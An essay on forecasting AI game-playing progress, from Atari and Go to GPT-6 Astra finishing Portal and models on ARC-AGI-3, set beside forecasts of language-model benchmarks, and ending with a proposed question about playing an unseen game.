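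A stricter milestone, based on learning speed, is also taking longer than forecasters expected. In 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was that AI would learn the game in less than 30 minutes by February 2026. Later that year, the median moved to the end of April. Only about 60 people had made forecasts.

### Astra plays Portal

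In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player makes linked openings in walls and floors to get to places they couldn't otherwise reach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the run, which an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze set up. Astra received screenshots and the character's position, then sent a sequence of inputs for the game to carry out. The game paused while Astra generated its next inputs.

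According to KOCPC, each plan could contain up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds of play, and Astra had no walkthrough or web search. It made 3,336 tool calls in about 24 hours. The run would have cost $571 at normal prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

CozyBlaze hadn't expected a run like Astra's in Portal so soon, and recalled OpenAI's 2016 goal of solving many games with a single agent. The run is impressive because Astra had to work out a 3D space from still images and then move through it accurately. But CozyBlaze warned against treating it as a benchmark. Portal came out in 2007, so Astra's training data probably included descriptions of the game's solutions. A similar set-up for Montezuma's Revenge might not satisfy the Metaculus criteria, which allow only visual inputs and would rule out reading the character's position from the game.

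In early 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) was September 2028 for an agent winning on its first run. By late 2025, the median was May 2029. Astra's run doesn't resolve the question, since Portal 2 is longer than Portal and adds new mechanics, but it makes 2029 look late. The median was never very robust, as it came from only 17 or 18 forecasters.

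### Pokémon, Slay the Spire 2 and unseen games

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI was about 80% likely to be able to do and a harder one she thought it was about 20% likely to be able to do. She published her scores for the forecasts on Planned Obsolescence in August.

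For games, Cotra gave an 80% chance that an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI couldn't have special training for the game or more help than the Claude Plays Pokémon harness gave. Cotra counted this as achieved after the successful Claude runs of May and June. Nobody had tested a group of ten-year-olds, but she thought the 50 hours Fable 5 took were not far from what a child would need.

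She also argued that Fable learned more efficiently than a child, after adjusting for the size of a human brain. She roughly estimated that the child's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model performs 4 × 10¹¹ per token. At those rates, one second of the child's thinking uses as much computation as 2,500 tokens. If a person needs about 25 hours to finish the game, the model could use 225 million tokens without exceeding the child's computation. Anthropic didn't publish how many tokens Fable used. The comparison also leaves out what the model already knew about Pokémon.

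Her 20% forecast tried to exclude that advantage. An AI would have to win Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. It could practise for a similar amount of time, but it couldn't have trained on guides to the game or use a harness built for it. By August agents were far from this standard. Even with a harness designed for the game, agents in one project won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a level two steps higher.

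If nothing changes by 31 December, both game forecasts will have a Brier score of 0.04. That is a good score, but two forecasts are too few to show whether Cotra's probabilities were well calibrated. Across all five areas, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with games only a bit ahead of schedule. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

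Earlier bettors had tried to forecast more directly whether AI would play unseen games. In the forum discussion *Oh no, OpenAI hasn't been meaningfully advancing the frontier*, one bettor put the chance at about 30% that someone would show an AI playing a game from a genre it hadn't trained on in the nine months left. The bettor was tempted to go lower, partly because someone would have to find a genre that was missing from the training data, and might even have to invent one.

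## Which steps were foreseeable, and what carries over to language-model agents

Most of the forecasts scored so far predicted when a program would reach a certain level of play. It is harder to forecast what the next program can reuse from one game to another. The table compares the eight cases on both questions.

| Case | Newly reused | Still redone for a new game | What people expected | What happened |
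|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN to Agent57, 2013–2020 | Learning algorithm and settings | A new network | Even chance by 2026 of beating testers at all Atari games | 57 of 57 benchmark games in 2020 |
| AlphaGo to AlphaZero, 2015–2018 | Self-play and search | Rules, inputs, outputs and a new network | In 2014, a guess of ten years for Go | Go professional beaten in 2015, chess and shogi champions in 2017 |
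| MuZero and Dreamer, 2019–2025 | Planning or practice without a supplied simulator | A new world model and policy | The idea, but no date | MuZero matched AlphaZero and led Atari averages in 2019 |
| Universe and the Sonic contest, 2016–2019 | A little skill from other levels | Nearly everything | 70% for an impressive transfer result in 2017 | OpenAI dropped Universe; small gains in Sonic |
| Gato, Multi-Game Decision Transformers and AdA, 2021–2023 | One set of weights | Recordings and more training, except for AdA inside XLand | The experiment, but no date | One network for 41 Atari games in 2022 |
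| SIMA to Lumine 2, 2024–2026 | Weights, keyboard and mouse | Little in similar games, more training in distant ones | A thought experiment with no date | Lumine 2 finished Cyberpunk 2077's story |
| Language models in Pokémon and Minecraft, 2025–2026 | Weights trained mostly on other things | Parts of the harness | 80% for Pokémon by the end of 2026 | Claude finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Weights, prompt and harness | Exploration, by the model itself | "About one year" from February | Under 1% in March, 100% in November |

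In five of the eight cases, somebody gave a date or a probability. Progress came earlier than expected in Atari, Go and ARC-AGI-3, later than expected in transfer learning, and roughly on time in Pokémon. In the other three, people described the idea years ahead but didn't say when it would work.

### Trends in scores and changes in reuse

One possible lesson is that extrapolating a trend can predict scores on a fixed set of games, but not changes in what a system reuses. Brundage correctly forecast the median Atari score two years in a row this way. The same method could not have predicted the change from using a new network for every game to using one network for 41 games.

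But scores on a fixed test can also depart suddenly from their trend, as Go ratings did with AlphaGo. Even an average over many games can jump. The games in ARC-AGI-3 all use the same format, unlike the Atari games used to calculate the median score, and one weakness, such as a poor memory for earlier moves, can lower the score in every game. Fixing that weakness could then raise all the scores at once.

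### Removing knowledge and importing it

Many of the gains in generality came from removing knowledge that people had built in, or from training on broad data. AlphaZero learned without human games, and MuZero planned without a simulator. Claude and Lumine 2 instead started from models trained on huge amounts of text and images.

The pattern has plenty of exceptions. Agent57 passed the last four Atari games because its developers added components, and NitroGen did very badly in new games despite its huge collection of videos. The pattern is also too loose to be much use to forecasters, since both adding and removing knowledge count as support for it.

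It is more useful to ask a narrower question: which parts do people still make by hand for each game, and could a general method replace them? In 2025 the Gemini developer's harness for Pokémon labelled doors and puzzle pieces on a map. About a year later, Fable 5 finished FireRed from raw screenshots.

### Obstacles that fall quickly

Two cases suggest that a long period without progress is weak evidence that an obstacle will last. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents scored below the human tester for about six years, then several passed that score within months of each other in 2018. Claude Opus 4.6 spent months in Pokémon's Victory Road, and the next version got out.

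However, this list leaves out unsolved problems, such as catastrophic forgetting and the inability of Atari agents to switch to a new goal without retraining.

A sudden success can also be narrower than it sounds. Go-Explore's record scores in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, relied on help that most real tasks don't offer.

### Extrapolating ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of simple extrapolation because its official scores rose from almost nothing to almost everything within six months. A straight line through percentages would soon pass 100%, so forecasters often convert a score p to log-odds first:

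log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds. GPT-5.5's 0.43% in May becomes −5.4, GPT-5.6's 7.78% on 9 July becomes −2.5, Claude Opus 5's 30.16% on 24 July becomes −0.8, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September becomes +0.5.

The table shows the scores predicted for 3 September, when ARC Prize published Astra's results, by straight lines fitted to different sets of earlier scores. The fits also use the March score of 0.50% and the 1 June score of 1.5%, and they date the May score to mid-May.

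| Scores used | Change in log-odds per 30 days | Implied score on 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| March and May | −0.1 | 0.3% |
| All five, March to 24 July | +1.1 | 44% |
| Four, May to 24 July | +1.8 | 80% |
| Two, 9 and 24 July | +3.3 | 97% |
| *Actual, standard harness* | | 62.7% |
| *Actual, provider's harness* | | 99.9% |

The line from May to July is at −1.13 on 24 July and rises by 0.061 a day, so 41 days later it reaches −1.13 + 41 × 0.061 = 1.37. Converting back from log-odds gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.37), or 80%.

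A forecaster in May had almost no chance of getting this right by extending a straight line through past scores. ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26% in its launch announcement, then made the scoring more generous in April. Someone who overlooked that change would have seen a rising trend, but even that trend reaches only 1–2% by September. A line through the scores from March to 1 June reaches only 11% by January 2027, so the Manifold traders who gave about even odds of a 50% score by then were evidently allowing for a jump.

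By late July the direction was obvious, but the predicted score depended heavily on the starting point. Including the flat spring scores gives 44%, and leaving out March gives 80%. Even dating the May score to the first of the month lowers the 80% to 71%. The method had some success, since the actual score with the standard harness falls inside this range, but the range is too wide to be very helpful.

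The steep rise in July also came partly from comparing different companies' models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models scored around 20%. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a month before GPT-5.6. If ARC Prize had listed a score like that in June, the line would have risen earlier and less steeply in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so its score might have been different with more reasoning.

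### How the harness changes the answer

On 29 July, OpenAI reported that better memory settings raised GPT-5.6's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. A forecaster who added this gain to the 1.37 from the May-to-July line would have predicted 2.77, or 94%, which is fairly close to the 98.6% Astra scored with the provider's harness at maximum effort.

The adjustment worked partly by luck. Astra gained 3.7 in log-odds between the two harnesses at maximum effort, far more than GPT-5.6 had, so better memory evidently doesn't add a fixed amount to every model. Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near the ends of the scale. Astra scored 98.6% and 99.9% at two effort settings. Those scores are 2.7 apart in log-odds, a larger gap than between 7.78% and 30.16%, but the difference could come from a few game levels.

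Still, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of line. A question about whether a model would "reach 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by September" would have had a different answer for each harness unless it specified one.

### What forecasters expected of language models in 2025

Forecasts about language models were also most accurate on fixed tests. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

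| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

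On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no progress after o3 would have missed by 30. Forecasters therefore anticipated most of the improvement, although two of the four errors were above 10 points.

Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some didn't extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might look dangerous. The second mistake was about company behavior, so a better trend line wouldn't have prevented it.

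The same people did worse on effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are a very small sample, but the contrast with their benchmark forecasts resembles the one in games between forecasting a score and forecasting what a system will be useful for.

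Another crowd did reasonably well on a fixed test. The final forecast on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, gave a 54% probability to the correct range for the winning score in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which was 20–30%. The deadline was close by then, so this was much easier than forecasting a year ahead.

### Do combined indices move more smoothly?

If the Atari median was easy to extrapolate because it combined many games, a combination of many language-model tests might be too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using the formula

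score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D). The lines drawn through the ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore make sense if capability grows steadily and a single number describes it well.

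Epoch AI keeps an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

The index is smoother than most single tests, but it has still had surprises. GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while no later model had led for much more than three months. Ho and colleagues found that a forecaster extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date because it was the worst time to ignore reasoning models, so the small error is encouraging.

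Such a change is hard to recognise while it is happening. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with realistic noise, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. They recommend treating its signals as a reason to look more closely.

A forecaster may also learn little from a smooth index about the test they care about. The table compares index scores from Epoch AI with scores on ARC-AGI-3.

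| Model | Capabilities index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.16% |

From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, the index rose by 3.7 points and the ARC-AGI-3 score didn't rise. From GPT-5.5 to Opus 5, the index rose by 2.9 points, which is within its margin of error, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose seventyfold. No single value of α fits both steps, so even a perfect forecast of the index would have missed the jump in the ARC-AGI-3 score.

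Part of the problem is that new benchmarks are hard to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models score near zero on them. Scores that low make it hard to tell a model that is about to succeed from one that is years away.

### A board game that models couldn't learn

Some obstacles have also weakened quickly for language-model agents. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models could learn Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure game about exploring a wilderness. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the opening segment up to 30 times and could take notes between attempts.

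The models' scores stayed flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. The main cause was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert took 0.6 fatigue per round, random play took 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. With an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

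Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score after two. In late July, the difference was around zero or negative. But in October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more.

GPT-6 Astra's results looked even better at first. It got a perfect score in over half its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because the test was meant to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find one trick. As with Go-Explore, the highest scores overstated how much of the original problem had been solved, though the improvement in learning from practice was real.

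Slay the Spire followed a similar course. In October 2026, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI reported that leading models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, leading models could barely win. In August, Cotra's 20% forecast about the game's sequel looked sure to remain unmet, but these results make that less certain.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

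The eight cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. DeepMind was behind most of the systems in five of them, often with the same researchers and ideas. The cases are also famous mainly because they worked. Only Universe clearly failed, and many smaller projects that promised general game-playing must have disappeared without anyone recording a forecast. Any pattern in these cases may therefore partly reflect which projects people remember.

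Leading language models also share much more of their training than Atari agents did. Each Atari agent learned from scratch, and different agents failed on different games. On benchmarks with over 40 results, the formula used by Ho and colleagues explains about 81% of the variation in scores, so one number captures most of the differences between models. A forecaster who misjudges the next generation of models will therefore tend to be wrong in the same direction on many tests, so combining tests removes less error than combining unrelated games would.

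Finally, companies choose what to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found that three sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. Those three relied largely on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without any tools, and it did not speed up. This may be because companies hadn't trained for those conditions, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

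Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 raised the same issue. The researcher Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar puzzles.

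Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 in some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by less. This seems the most plausible reading, and it means a forecast for a well-known benchmark is partly a forecast of how much attention companies will give it. Atari was a target too, but researchers took years to produce the kind of gain that now sometimes takes weeks.

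These objections weaken the case for using the dates in game history as a guide to language models. They count less against the practical habits that would have helped in both periods, such as checking what a system can do with a better harness and asking whether one missing ability explains most of its failures.

### A forecasting question about an unseen game

A good question would remove the ambiguities that made earlier forecasts so hard to score. Earthborne Rangers is a useful model because Epoch AI fixed the amount of practice and gave people almost the same information as the agents. But it is a card game with a text interface, and companies now know about it. The question below uses a game that nobody can have trained for:

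*Will an AI model play a newly released commercial video game at least as well as the median human newcomer, in a test held between 1 October and 31 December 2027?*

| Condition | What the question fixes |
|---|---|
| Game | Drawn at random on 1 October from single-player games released on Steam in September, excluding sequels, remakes and games with fewer than 500 reviews |
| Models | The three public models that rank highest on a named capability index that day, with no training on the game and no internet access |
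| Interface | Screen images in, keyboard and mouse out, with the game running at normal speed |
| Practice | 20 hours of game time, then two scored sessions of two hours each, with the better one counting |
| Harness | One published harness, finished before the draw, plus the memory features that each developer offers all its customers; code may read the screen but not the game's memory |
| Human baseline | 20 adults who play video games weekly but have not played this one, with the same practice and no guides |
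| Score | Share of objectives completed, from a list that two judges write before the scored sessions; any strategy that works through the normal controls counts |
| Resolution | Yes if any of the three models reaches the human median, no if none does, and void if nobody runs the test by 31 December |

Excluding sequels matters because a new game can have familiar mechanics. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes giving Claude a card game in March 2026, the month it was released. The game was new, but it kept the central mechanics of a very popular predecessor, which models' training data could have covered at length.

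The harness rule follows a distinction Chollet drew in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer.

The human baseline should include people who give up, with a score of zero for any session they miss. ARC Prize's baseline for each level leaves out people who failed that level, and Epoch AI left out two of its 15 participants, who dropped out early. The rule about strategies settles in advance how to handle a case like Astra's overpowered card. Voiding the question if nobody runs the test avoids the problem with "weakly general AI", where it is hard to tell whether AI lacks an ability or nobody has demonstrated it.

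A forecaster could begin by estimating how often the draw would produce a game that waits for the player, since language models do much better when they have time to think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of eligible games wait, and that the forecaster gives a model a 75% chance of success in those games and a 25% chance in the rest. The overall probability is then 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 40%. Forecasting should close before the draw, because learning that the chosen game waits for the player would raise this estimate to 75%.
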